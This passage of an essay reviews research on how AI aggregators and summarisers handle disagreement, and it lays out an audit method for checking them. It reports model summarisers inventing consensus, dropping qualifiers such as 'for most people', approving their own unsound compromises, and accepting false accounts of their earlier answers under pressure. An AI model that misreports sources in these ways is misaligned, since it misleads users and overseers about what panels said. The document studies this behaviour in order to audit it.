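AggAgent already records much of the missing information. When it submits its answer, it also fills in a separate field explaining how it weighed the runs and settled their conflicts. A designer could show this field to the user with almost no extra work. The explanation would still be the aggregator's own account, so it could contain the same mistakes as the answer.

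Parulekar and colleagues' method shows support more directly. It breaks 12 answers into steps, merges steps that mean the same thing, and counts how many answers contain each one. A step's weight is the share of answers that contain it multiplied by the average weight of its best-supported set of premises. If 8 of 12 answers contain a step and that average is 0.5, the step's weight is 0.33. The method displays the best-supported reasoning behind each competing answer. In one tax question, the 12 answers split six to six, and the display showed that the six wrong answers came from an arithmetic slip.

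This openness didn't reduce accuracy. The method scored 69.4 percent, about the same as voting, but used four times as many tokens. Eighteen people then used the displays to find the main step behind an answer and the point where two answers diverged. They were about as accurate as with vote tallies or debate transcripts, but took a median of 3.4 minutes per question, compared with 5.1 for tallies and 4.4 for transcripts.

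### Agreement that nobody reached

A synthesiser can also invent a compromise, which is worse than hiding a split. Masłowski and Chudziak (2026) studied this in *Towards Mitigating Fabricated Consensus*, using 90 simulated meetings of a crisis committee with a fixed budget. They introduced shocks, such as conflicting sensor readings, to push the committee towards deadlock. Gemini 3 Flash then wrote up the outcome, and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether the record of the debate supported each sentence.

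The record supported only 29 percent of the content in high-conflict meetings and 18 percent in low-conflict ones. Masłowski and Chudziak then sent the unsupported sentences back for up to three repair attempts, which raised these figures to 62 and 59 percent. If less than 95 percent of a text had support after that, the system withheld it and published a list of the unresolved claims and conflicting sources instead. This happened in 75 percent of the high-conflict meetings and 60 percent of the low-conflict ones.

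The low starting figures are much weaker evidence of misreporting than they appear. The prompt pushed the synthesiser to find a consensus and gave it no way to report that there wasn't one, so the figures show what a model writes when it has to produce agreement. A new recommendation or a linking sentence could also count as unsupported without misrepresenting anybody. If invented agreement were the main cause of the low figures, high-conflict meetings should have scored worse, but they scored better. The researchers point out that one model's verdicts serve as both the check and the measure of success, and that nobody has yet compared those verdicts with human ones.

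When Gemini 3 Flash checked texts it had written, it approved unsound compromises 85.6 percent of the time. The stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected far more of them.

Masłowski and Chudziak also showed 33 people, mostly students and graduates in technical subjects, the debate records with both kinds of report. Two-thirds found the ordinary synthesis more fluent and diplomatic. But in the scenario that ended in deadlock, 76 percent judged the report of disagreement more faithful to the evidence, and they trusted it more (3.27 on a five-point scale, against 2.45 for the synthesis). However, these readers could see the debate itself, which most users of a synthesis can't.

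### Qualifications that become general claims

A synthesiser can also repeat a claim but omit its qualifications. In the ibuprofen case, two models wrote that an occasional dose is fine "for most people", but the summary dropped those three words. The woman would have known from them that there were exceptions, even if the third model had never mentioned diuretics.

*Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 summaries that ten models wrote of scientific papers, looking for three kinds of overgeneralization. A summary might drop a quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes one about patients in general. It might change the past tense to the present, so that "the treatment reduced pain" becomes "the treatment reduces pain". Or it might turn a finding into a recommendation.

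Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one such general claim. The summaries contained them far more often, and asking for accuracy usually made things worse:

| Model | General claims after a plain request | General claims when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| DeepSeek | 46 of 100 | 87 of 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

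A designer therefore can't rely on telling the synthesiser to "be accurate". Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's wording is, helped more. The odds of a general claim were 76 percent lower at a temperature of zero than at the more usual 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with the experts who summarise medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the experts' odds of containing a general claim. The paper's abstract calls this "nearly five times more likely", which somewhat overstates the difference because odds are not the same as probabilities. If 20 percent of the experts' summaries contained a general claim, 55 percent of the models' summaries would, which is less than three times as many.

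In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that the study counts every broadening of a claim as an error, without separating exaggeration from reasonable inference. Peters and Chin-Yee accept that some generalisations are justified, but say they used the original text as their standard because a user who asks for a summary wants that text's claims. The objection is strong when a reader wants to know what a trial means for patients, but weaker when an aggregator claims to report what a panel said, because replacing "most people" with "people" changes what the panel is reported to have said.

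These models summarised one text at a time, so the study doesn't show what happens when several answers carry different qualifications. Its newest models date from early 2025, and nobody seems to have repeated it on current ones. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, but the differences between companies were just as striking. None of the three Claude models' summaries differed significantly from the original abstracts, while LLaMA 3.3's summaries had about 39 times the abstracts' odds of making a general claim.

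## How people rate model-written summaries of their opinions

When the panellists are people, researchers can ask them whether a summary represents their views, instead of tracking each claim by its support level. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of these judgements in a dataset called DeliberationBank and concluded that models represent minority opinions less well than others. A year earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had reported that their system, the Habermas Machine, gave minorities at least their full weight.

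### DeliberationBank

DeliberationBank covers ten questions. Five offer two sides, such as whether US tariffs will do good or harm, and five are open-ended, such as how AI has changed people's lives. The researchers built it in three stages:

1. For each question, 300 people in the United States wrote down their opinions, which gave 3,000 opinions in all.
2. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, summarised batches of these opinions and produced 750 summaries.
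3. Another 4,500 people each wrote an opinion on one of the questions, rated a summary from 1 to 5, and compared it with a second summary.

People rated the summaries on four dimensions: representativeness (how much the summary reflects the rater's own perspective), informativeness, neutrality, and policy approval (whether the rater would want policymakers to use it).

The raters' own opinions were not among those the models had summarised. Suppose a rater opposes tariffs because they would make her medicines more expensive, and the summary doesn't mention medicines. She would give it a low rating, even though perhaps nobody in the batch had raised the point. Her rating measures how well the summary represents someone like her, not whether the model accurately reported the opinions it was given.

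### Predicting the ratings

To test more models without recruiting more people, Zhu and colleagues trained a small language model, DeliberationJudge, to predict the ratings. Despite its name, it scores summaries and doesn't choose between panellists' answers. It takes a question, one person's opinion and a summary, and returns a score from 0 to 1 on each dimension. The researchers trained it on 3,600 of the 4,500 sets of ratings and comparisons and tested it on the other 900. They put the ratings and comparisons on a scale from −1 to 7, then rescaled them to run from 0 to 1, so one point on the raters' five-point scale equals 0.125.

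DeliberationJudge's scores had an average correlation of about 0.48 with people's judgements. The best general-purpose model in that comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had an average correlation of about 0.20. The gap was smaller on representativeness alone, where the correlation was 0.47 for DeliberationJudge and 0.37 for GPT-5 when given five examples.

The comparison gives DeliberationJudge an advantage because it was trained on thousands of judgements about the same ten questions. When the researchers tried it on two new questions, its correlation fell to 0.20 for representativeness and 0.05 for informativeness. Even a correlation of 0.47 leaves most of the variation in ratings unexplained. Because only one person judged each combination of opinion and summary, some of that variation is probably noise that no predictor could do much to explain.

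DeliberationJudge is also only moderately good at ranking summarisers. Its ranking of the five original models by representativeness had a correlation of 0.60 with the human ranking. With only five models, a random order would do at least that well about 17 percent of the time.

### The shortfall for minority opinions

Zhu and colleagues then had 18 models summarise between 10 and 300 of the original opinions, and used DeliberationJudge to score each summary against every opinion in its batch. This time the scores represent the people who wrote the opinions, but those people never saw the summaries, so the scores are predictions of how they would have rated them.

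The models' averages over all four dimensions ranged from 0.550 for the tiny Qwen3-0.6B to 0.622 for GPT-5 mini, or from about 3.4 to 4.0 on the five-point scale. Most of the larger models scored near the top of that range.

To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and defined a minority in two ways. They asked people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans, and they used a program to pick out the 10% of opinions whose content was most unusual among people who took the same side or wrote about the same theme. For each definition, they compared the minority's average representativeness score with everyone else's.

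| Minority | Question | Shortfall in score | Shortfall in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who said they differed from most | Tariffs | Up to 0.08 | Up to 0.64 |
| People who said they differed from most | AI in people's lives | About 0.02 | About 0.16 |
| Opinions with unusual content | Tariffs | 0.03 on average | 0.24 |
| Opinions with unusual content | AI in people's lives | 0.04 on average | 0.32 |

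The program's method gave a similar result across all ten questions, with an average shortfall of 0.036. Groups of the same size chosen at random had a shortfall of only 0.001, so comparing a small group with a large one doesn't explain the difference. The shortfall also varied little between models, from 0.031 to 0.040, so switching to a different summariser would help little.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that the shortfall was largest on tariffs because few people said they were in the minority on that question, which made them easier to overlook. That is plausible, but they didn't vary the minority's share while keeping the question the same. When the program picked out a tenth of the opinions on both questions, tariffs had the smaller shortfall. It is therefore still unclear how the shortfall depends on the minority's share.

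It is also unclear how much of this is lost dissent. The two kinds of minority overlapped by less than 10 percent. One person who claimed to differ from most people had written only that more data was needed on tariffs, which many others also thought. The program picked out someone who used AI to help ferment kombucha, a detail that a summary for policymakers can omit without misleading anyone. It also picked out someone who thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. That is closer to the warning about diuretics, because a count of supporters and opponents wouldn't show such an unusual reason.

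The true shortfall could be larger or smaller than these figures. An uncertain predictor tends to give scores near the average, which would shrink the measured gap between groups. But DeliberationJudge may also give low scores to unusual wording even when the person who wrote it would have been content with the summary.

### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, put their summaries in front of the people concerned. Over 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part, mostly in groups of about five, on questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. The Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, works like this:

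1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion.
2. A language model, trained on statements that earlier groups had rated highly, drafts 16 candidate group statements.
3. A second, smaller model reads each participant's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, with equal weight for each person, and selects a winner. The system repeats the process to produce several statements.
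5. The participants rank these statements themselves, read the winner, and privately write critiques of it.
6. The system drafts and selects new statements in the light of the critiques. The participants rank these too, and then choose between the first winner and the revised one.

Participants preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 percent of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later and they had worked on it. To check, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank statements from two versions of the system, only one of which was given the critiques. They still preferred the statements that used the critiques.

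In a separate experiment without critiques, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. The mediators were participants with some training and a cash incentive, not professionals. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer, more informative, and better at capturing the majority's perspective. They found no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority view.

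#### The weight of the minority

Tessler and colleagues also measured how far each statement leaned towards the minority. They used a program to convert every opinion and statement into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then place it on a line between "I agree" and "I disagree". They treated each statement's position as a weighted average of the majority's and the minority's positions, and worked out the weights.

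The minority made up 29 percent of a group on average. Its weight was 0.29 in the first statements, equal to its share, and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale from 0 (fully against) to 100 (fully in favour), with the majority at 80 and the minority at 20, a weight of 0.29 would put the statement at about 63 and a weight of 0.36 at about 58. The researchers' explanation is that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

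But a statement could reach 58 by explaining the minority's reasons or just by supporting the majority less firmly. In the ibuprofen case, a summary that changed "is fine" to "is probably fine" would move towards the third model's answer without mentioning diuretics. The measure is also rough, since an opinion's place on the line accounted for only about 41 percent of the variation in how strongly people said they agreed.

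People's own opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, regardless of how much weight the statements gave to minorities. The majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of the discussions and the minority in 20 to 26 percent.

### Critics and follow-up work

The best-known objection is that the system has the wrong aim. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the system overvalues agreement, keeps participants from reasoning with one another, and can't conclude that their positions are irreconcilable. Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, has similar doubts about the nature of the agreement it produces. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be organised around consensus.

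Tessler and colleagues wrote that a group statement needn't express a single view, and that people may endorse one because it fairly describes a "settled disagreement". The procedure allows statements such as "we agree on X but disagree on Y". However, the system selects statements by how highly it predicts people will rank them, so it chooses an accurate account of a split only if it predicts that people will prefer that account to the alternatives.

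In *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra raises the objection most directly relevant to faithfulness. He asks whether participants have come to understand one another or the machine has merely found a "linguistic compromise" that leaves the underlying tensions in place. Participants could give a summary high approval ratings in either case.

The system's designers share some of this concern. In a follow-up article, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation*, they warn that seeking endorsement from very large groups "might lead to short, bland statements that say little of substance". They note that the drafting model has no special mechanism for producing varied candidates. A voting rule can't select a statement that includes the minority's reason if none of the candidates does. They also suggest letting participants see and correct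 the system's predictions of their preferences.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) instead proposes a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence and lets them avoid the statements they dislike most. This would protect a minority from a statement it rejects, but not from an inoffensive one that omits its views.

### Why the two results may differ

Part of the difference may arise because the Habermas Machine revises its statements after people object, whereas the models in DeliberationBank write only one summary. Revision can explain the rise from 0.29 to 0.36, but not the initial 0.29, because the minority already had its full share before anyone had written a critique.

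The models' objectives probably matter more. The Habermas Machine's drafting model had learned from statements that groups liked, and its voting rule counted every member equally, so a lone dissenter in a group of five had a fifth of the votes. Zhu and colleagues asked general-purpose models for an overall summary of the comments and didn't mention minorities in the instructions.

The number of opinions differs too. A statement of about 125 words can deal with five people's opinions one by one, but a summary of 1,000 opinions has to group them, and an unusual reason may not fit any group. (Average scores in DeliberationBank rose as the batches grew from 10 to about 100 opinions and then levelled off, but an average can't show what happened to the unusual ones.)

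The two studies also measured different things, so both results could be true of the same text. Tessler and colleagues counted whoever took the less popular side as the minority, and measured how far the statement leaned towards that side. Zhu and colleagues counted people who felt unusual or had unusual things to say, often on the popular side, and measured how much of their perspective the summary contained. A statement on the voting age would do well on the first measure if it leaned towards the opponents in proportion to their numbers, but it would do badly on the second if it omitted one opponent's worry about pressure from parents. Applying both measures to the same statements would show how much the two studies' results actually conflict.

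### What a person's approval can show

A person who reads a summary of her own opinion knows what she meant, including things she didn't manage to write down, so she can provide evidence that no outside rater can. If she says the summary missed her point, that is strong evidence of a problem with the summary or with her original text.

A rater's approval of a summary is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on what she was asked. The Habermas Machine's participants rated how strongly they agreed with a statement, while DeliberationBank's raters rated how far it represented their perspective. People on both sides of a debate about the voting age could agree with the sentence "Any change to the voting age should take young people's interests seriously," although it contains neither side's view. Someone who was asked whether it represented her might notice what was missing. The Habermas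 Machine's statements were not usually this empty. Agreement ratings alone couldn't have shown this, but outside raters found the statements more informative than those written by human mediators.

People may also accept someone else's words as their own. At the end of each discussion, Tessler and colleagues asked participants what now best expressed their perspective. In 67 percent of answers, they chose the final group statement over their own original opinion. Yet in 60 percent of answers to another question, they said their view had not changed. So in at least 27 percent of cases, participants reported no change of view but thought the group's statement expressed it better than their own text, perhaps because the machine wrote better than they did.

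A more recent experiment gives a reason for caution. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. A model then wrote a paragraph for each person, based on their rating of the proposal, their notes or their full text. The researchers asked participants to edit the model's paragraph until it reflected their opinion. Participants changed it only 23 percent of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph 63 percent of the time. When they preferred it, about half said it reflected their opinion better.

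Readers who didn't know which paragraphs came from a model rated the same writers as 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident, on scales from 0 to 100, when they read the model's versions. Most writers said they wouldn't want to seem more extreme. Warning them that AI tends to have this effect didn't make them edit more or change their preference. Telling the model to preserve their stance didn't significantly reduce the effect.

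The experiment used one person's text, not a summary of a group. It also mainly compared readers' impressions of two paragraphs, and a hesitant paragraph may understate what its writer thinks. Still, it shows that approval from the person represented doesn't guarantee that readers will understand her as she wishes. She may well approve a summary that changes "I'd lean against it" to "opposes it".

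Approval ratings have two further limits, even when people judge carefully. First, each person, like a Delphi panellist, can check only the account of her own view. If nine people favour a proposal and one opposes it, all ten could approve a summary stating that "some were in favour and others against", even though it hides the nine-to-one split. Second, an average can hide the low ratings of people whose views were left out. If 90 people rate a summary 5 and the ten dissenters rate it 1, the average is still 4.6. Researchers need to report the dissenters' ratings separately, as Zhu and colleagues did with their predicted scores.

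### Asking a model whether a summary represents it

A designer could ask a panel of models the same question. In the ibuprofen case, the designer would show the third model the summary and ask whether it represented that model's answer. But the reply would also be model output and could contain its own errors.

A model may accept a false account of what it said. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a test in which researchers calmly told 15 models that they had made a different choice from their real one. DeepSeek-R1 accepted this 1.5 percent of the time when its first reply had included its reasoning, but 51.7 percent when the reply had contained only the choice. Three other models also became significantly easier to mislead without their reasoning, while one became harder. Some models that reliably corrected the false report gave up the same choice under slight social pressure. Approval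 given in response to a question like "The others are happy with this summary, are you?" could therefore be weak evidence that the summary is accurate.

Attribution also affects whether a model keeps its answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model tended to keep an earlier answer when it was presented as the model's own, but not when it was attributed to another model. The third model might therefore be more likely to drop its warning about diuretics if the designer removed the panellists' names.

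Models that stand in for people may also agree more readily than those people would. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave each model the first answer of a real participant in one of 100 discussions of a logic problem. About a fifth of the people never posted, while the models almost always did. After adjustments for such differences, the groups of models still reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the human groups. This matters for proposals such as *Habermolt* (2026), which would have AI representatives deliberate for people to save them the time spent reading and writing. The representatives' approval of a statement would be poor evidence that the people approve of it.

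Asking a person whether a summary of her opinion is accurate can reveal a misreading that nobody else would notice, because what she wrote is an incomplete record of what she thinks. But a model's saved answer and reasoning are most of what a summary has to represent, so asking the model for approval adds little to comparing the summary with the saved text. That comparison would reveal the missing warning about diuretics even if the third model had no objection.

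## How to audit an aggregator

An auditor compares an aggregator's reports with the panellists' original answers, on enough questions to distinguish systematic errors from chance ones. The auditor might work for the company that runs the aggregator, for a customer or for a university, but needs access to those original answers. Researchers have tried most of the eight steps below separately, on models or on people, but nobody seems to have run all eight on one aggregator.

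| Step | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| 1. Save every first answer word for word | Tested on models |
| 2. List the minority claims before reading the report | Software tested on documents; blind coding carried over from research on people |
| 3. Mark how the report treats each claim | Tested on models |
| 4. Plant right and wrong dissents | Parts tested on models, but not the whole |
| 5. Reorder the answers, mask the names, change the aggregator | Tested on models, mostly judges |
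| 6. Compare the result with a plain vote or median | Tested on models and people |
| 7. Let the panellists object to the draft | Carried over from human panels |
| 8. Publish the split beside the answer | Carried over from human panels, with a few tests on readers |

### Recording what the panel said

The auditor first saves every panellist's answer word for word, before any panellist has read another's. Asking a model again can't reliably replace a lost first answer. The auditor should also save the prompts, the order in which the aggregator received the answers, and each model's version label, since a company can change a model during a test.

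If the panellists interact, an auditor needs a private estimate and a public answer from each one in every later round. In the experiments in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each model wrote both in every round. By comparing them, the auditor can find dissent that a panellist kept from the group. The aggregator isn't to blame for omitting that dissent, because it never received it.

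Next, a coder who hasn't seen the aggregator's report lists every claim that only a minority of the panel made. For each claim, the coder records which models made it, their reasons, and the passage it comes from. A coder who had already read the report would tend to notice the claims it includes and overlook the ones it omits, which would make the aggregator look better than it is.

The auditor has to define "minority" in advance, because the choice can change the result. The two definitions that Zhu and colleagues used, for example, picked out groups that hardly overlapped. For a panel of models, it is enough to call a claim a minority claim if fewer than half of the panellists made it. The coder should also note whether the others contradicted the claim or just didn't mention it. In the ibuprofen panel, two models didn't mention diuretics. If they had written that diuretics make no difference,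 a faithful report would have had to present an open dispute.

Software can do part of the listing. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) describes a system that breaks documents into claims, ties each claim to its source passage and merges duplicates. It first groups similar claims, then merges two only if another model finds that each follows from the other, because similar claims can conflict, as "30 killed" and "47 killed" do. Without that check, the share of merged pairs that belonged together fell from 90 to 71 percent. In an audit, merging "safe with a diuretic" and "unsafe with a diuretic" would erase the dissent before anyone had looked for it. The system also links claims that contradict each other, which gives the coder a first draft of the panel's disputes.

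The coder then opens the report and gives each listed claim one of four marks:

- Accurate: the report gives the claim at its original strength, with its main reason and the right support level.
- Weakened: the report makes the claim milder or leaves out the reason for it.
- Misattributed: the report credits the claim to the wrong panellists or the wrong number of them.
- Missing: the report doesn't contain the claim.

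The retention rate is the share of claims marked accurate. Majority claims need to be marked in the same way, as a baseline. Wu and colleagues measured retention for their council of models in much the same way, but they counted a point as retained even if the reader couldn't tell who had made it.

These marks start from the panel's claims, so they can't reveal agreement that the aggregator invented. To catch that, the coder also checks each statement in the report about what the panel thinks against the saved answers. The two checks need separate scores. In *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization* (2025), which tested summaries of political views, evaluators scored coverage and faithfulness separately. But they were also told to look for omitted arguments when scoring faithfulness, so a low faithfulness score could mean that the summary had invented something or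 left something out.

### Planting dissent

The auditor often can't tell which real minority claims are true. To test whether the aggregator treats right and wrong dissent differently, the auditor can plant both kinds. For the ibuprofen question, the auditor would take three saved answers that all approve an occasional dose and add a sentence to one of them. In one version, the sentence is the true warning about diuretics. In another, it is a false warning that nobody should take ibuprofen with milk. The aggregator writes a report on each version, and the auditor checks what happened to the added sentence.

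The true and false sentences must match in length, tone, confidence and position, and offer about the same amount of reasoning. Otherwise the test may measure only how the aggregator responds to style. It also helps to show some of the altered answers to a person who doesn't know about the planted sentences. If that person can pick them out, the aggregator may be able to as well.

A faithful report would include both planted sentences, since a panellist made both claims, and would give the reasons so that readers could judge them. An aggregator that only has to be correct should accept the true claim and reject the false one. Testing just one kind can therefore give a misleading ranking. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* reports that, on school mathematics problems, a plain judge chose the right answer 89.6 percent of the time when the majority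 had it, but only 6.7 percent when a minority did. A model that solved each problem afresh scored 76.9 and 34.7 percent in the same two cases. Testing only right dissents would favour the fresh solution, while testing only wrong dissents would favour the judge.

Those dissents arose naturally. The closest precedent for planting them is *Summary of a Haystack* (2024), which used a model to generate roughly 100 documents containing insights chosen in advance, then checked which insights appeared in summaries. The test didn't rely on a coder to find the insights, because the documents containing each one were already known. But every insight was in at least five documents, so the test can't show what happens to a claim with a single supporter.

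### Changing one thing at a time

The auditor next varies the conditions while keeping the answers the same. The auditor first runs the aggregator several times on the same input, because its reports vary by chance, then rotates the answers so that each appears once in every position, and counts how often each claim survives. Without the rotation, an effect of position can be mistaken for an effect of content. Wu and colleagues' council always received GPT's answer as A, Gemini's as B and Claude's as C, on all 100 questions. If points made only by Claude had survived less often than points made only by GPT, nobody could have told whether the cause was their content or their position.

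Masking the models' names shows whether the aggregator keeps a well-known model's claims more often because of that model's reputation. Most tests of the effects of order and names have used judges, and synthesisers may behave differently.

Replacing the aggregator helps to locate the fault. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, had various models summarise film reviews. About 40 percent of the films had reviews that directly opposed each other on at least one aspect. When the models had to settle the conflicts while writing, GPT-5 and Qwen-14B did reasonably well, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse with the same set-up. If a dissent disappears under one aggregator but survives under two others, the first aggregator is the likely cause. If all three drop it, the auditor should check the instructions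 and the length limit.

An audit should also compare the aggregator with a plain vote or, for numbers, the median. A vote takes little compute, and the program that counts it can print the exact split. If an aggregator is no more accurate than the vote and also hides the split, users would be better off with the vote.

Free text has to be prepared before anyone can count it. In Aghaebe and colleagues' method, a model first records whether each critic liked or disliked each of seven aspects of a film, such as its plot and pacing. A formula then finds the overall description that differs least from the critics' views taken together, and a model puts it into words. The method performed consistently well across models, including weaker ones.

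However, a formula doesn't necessarily protect a minority. Suppose seven of ten critics like the plot and three don't. "Good plot" contradicts three critics and "bad plot" contradicts seven, so a formula that minimizes total disagreement will choose "good plot". The advantage of a formula is that the choice is explicit, so a program can print the three dissenters next to it.

### Objections and the published split

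The panellists should be able to object to the draft before publication. This step comes from human panels. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) advises organisers to share the final results with the panellists, for example in an online meeting where they can discuss any remaining disagreement. Objections are most useful while the writer can still act on them, as with peer review of earthquake studies.

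A model's answer can depend heavily on the wording and context of the request. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), scripted peers repeated a wrong answer to the small model Qwen3.5-4B. The model gave in on 8 percent of questions when it could see its own earlier answer and on 89 percent when it couldn't. The paper also found that models stating the majority's answer still internally represented the premise behind their original answer, although this doesn't prove that they still believed the premise.

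A designer should show each panellist its first answer next to the synthesiser's draft and ask it to reply privately, saying which sentences misstate that answer and which passage proves it. The auditor can then check the passage. A lack of objections is weak evidence that the draft is accurate, because models sometimes accept false accounts of what they said. Nobody seems to have tested whether panellists' objections make a synthesiser's reports more faithful. The repairs in Masłowski and Chudziak's crisis committee came from a separate checking model.

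Finally, the service publishes the split beside the answer. The user with the sore back might read: "Two of three models approved an occasional dose. One warned against it for people who take a diuretic, because the combination can injure the kidneys." Where possible, a program should count the split from the saved answers, so that the count doesn't depend on the aggregator.

Publishing the weights an aggregator gave its panellists isn't enough. The bridge estimates could have had the same plain average with or without a split, and *VERDICT* (2026) proves the same of an average with any fixed weights.

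### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an auditor puts 30 questions to five models and has a synthesiser report on each set of answers. The coders find 120 minority claims and 300 majority claims. The auditor then takes 100 other questions and plants one dissent in the answers to each, 50 correct and 50 wrong.

| Type of claim | Number | Reported accurately | Rate | 95% interval if claims are independent |
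|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 300 | 285 | 95% | 92–97% |
| Minority | 120 | 66 | 55% | 46–64% |
| Planted, correct | 50 | 30 | 60% | 46–72% |
| Planted, wrong | 50 | 28 | 56% | 42–69% |

The synthesiser reports 95 percent of the majority claims accurately but only 55 percent of the minority ones, a gap far too large to be due to chance. Of the 54 minority claims it got wrong, suppose it weakened 20, misattributed 6 and left out 28. An auditor who checked only whether the report mentioned each claim would have counted 92 of 120, or 77 percent, and missed 26 of the 54 errors. Weakened claims also need a different remedy from missing ones. An instruction to copy each panellist's hedging words might reduce weakening, while a longer report might reduce omissions.

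The planted dissents don't show whether the synthesiser can tell correct dissents from wrong ones. It reported correct dissents 4 percentage points more often, but the 95 percent interval for that difference runs from about −15 to +23 points. The synthesiser might therefore report correct dissents much more often than wrong ones, equally often, or less often. With 50 dissents of each kind, a test can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more. To detect a true difference of 4 points four times out of five, the auditor would need roughly 2,400 of each. A sensible auditor would report that the test was inconclusive, rather than that the synthesiser treats the two kinds alike.

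#### Why whole questions are the unit

The interval of 46 to 64 percent for minority claims is probably too narrow. It was calculated as if the 120 claims were independent, but the synthesiser wrote only 30 reports. If the synthesiser kept one report very short, it may have left out all four minority claims for that same reason.

The formula for the effective number of votes applies here too. If the outcomes of claims from the same question have a correlation of 0.3, the 120 claims are equivalent to about 63 independent claims, or 120 / (1 + 3 × 0.3), and the interval widens to about 43 to 67 percent. If each report kept all of its minority claims or none, there would be only 30 independent observations, and the interval would be about 37 to 73 percent.

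The auditor doesn't need to know the correlation, because resampling whole questions takes account of it:

1. Draw 30 questions at random from the 30, putting each one back after drawing it. Some will come up twice or more and others not at all.
2. Include all the claims from each question drawn. A question that comes up twice contributes its four minority claims twice.
3. Calculate the retention rate for this new set.
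4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The range that holds the middle 95 percent of the results is the interval.

Resampling single claims would split up claims from the same question and make the audit look more precise than it is, so Wu and colleagues resampled whole questions, each of which had between 16 and 77 criteria. Treating extra runs as independent data would also overstate the precision. If the auditor repeats the 30 questions with the answers in five different orders, the audit will have 600 marks on minority claims but still only 30 questions. The planted dissents avoid this problem because each one is in a different question.

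### What the Delphi guidelines require

A company could adapt the formal guidelines for human panels to a panel of models, but these guidelines contain surprisingly few requirements about dissent.

RAND's manual contains the Delphi Critical Appraisal Tool, a checklist of 16 questions for judging a Delphi study. *Proposal for a critical appraisal tool for studies using the Delphi method* (Grant and Khodyakov, 2025) later presented the tool in the medical journal *BMJ*. Four core questions concern anonymity, repeated rounds, statistical summaries and feedback. None of the 16 is solely about dissent, but three bear on it: whether the design avoids forcing a consensus, whether the researchers analysed the comments properly, and whether they followed reporting guidelines.

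The tool's last question, whether the study provides "a reasonable representation of panelists' views", is more useful to an auditor. But while a "no" on a core question should lower the overall rating by at least one level, a "no" on one of the other 12 may not lower it at all, so a study that mishandled the panellists' comments could still get the top rating.

Elsewhere in the manual, Khodyakov and colleagues also recommend quoting dissenters anonymously and using the comments to track continuing disagreements and identify the least common perspectives. They suggest running two similar panels at once to see whether the results agree. They also advise researchers to choose a measure of consensus in advance. When their team tried five kinds of measure, the results ranged from consensus on almost every question to consensus on none.

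Two reporting guidelines from 2024 set out what authors should publish. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* covers consensus methods in biomedicine, and none of its 35 checklist items mentions dissent. The closest ones require authors to describe how they processed the responses, what feedback the panel received, and whether the steering committee took part in the panel's decisions. Authors must also report the final outcome, list any items they changed or removed, and explain why.

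An author can satisfy the item on the final outcome by reporting only percentages of agreement, without any dissenter's reasons. The companion guide, *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, does include a good example of reporting those reasons. In a study of multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, one expert didn't agree that age affected patients' quality of life. The report gave the expert's reason, which was that older patients are more likely to have other illnesses that reduce it. The guide also notes that published examples of removed items are scarce.

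ACCORD followed its own advice when its steering committee overruled its panel. An item on the role of patients and the public needed 80 percent support in at least two rounds, but it got 87.5 percent in the first, 73.1 in the second and 76.0 in the third, so the panel had rejected it. The committee's 11 members unanimously restored it. They published the votes, quoted panellists who thought the item should be optional, and explained their decision, so readers who disagree have the information they need to challenge it.

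DELPHISTAR, the other guideline, covers the health and social sciences and does mention dissent. Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues (2024), in *Delphi studies in social and health sciences*, developed its 38 items through a Delphi study of people who run such studies. Item 27 requires information about how the researchers handled dissent and unclear results. It passed in the first round with 86 percent support, above the required 75 percent. Item 34 requires the results of every round as well as the final ones, so readers could see if a consensus was absent at the start.

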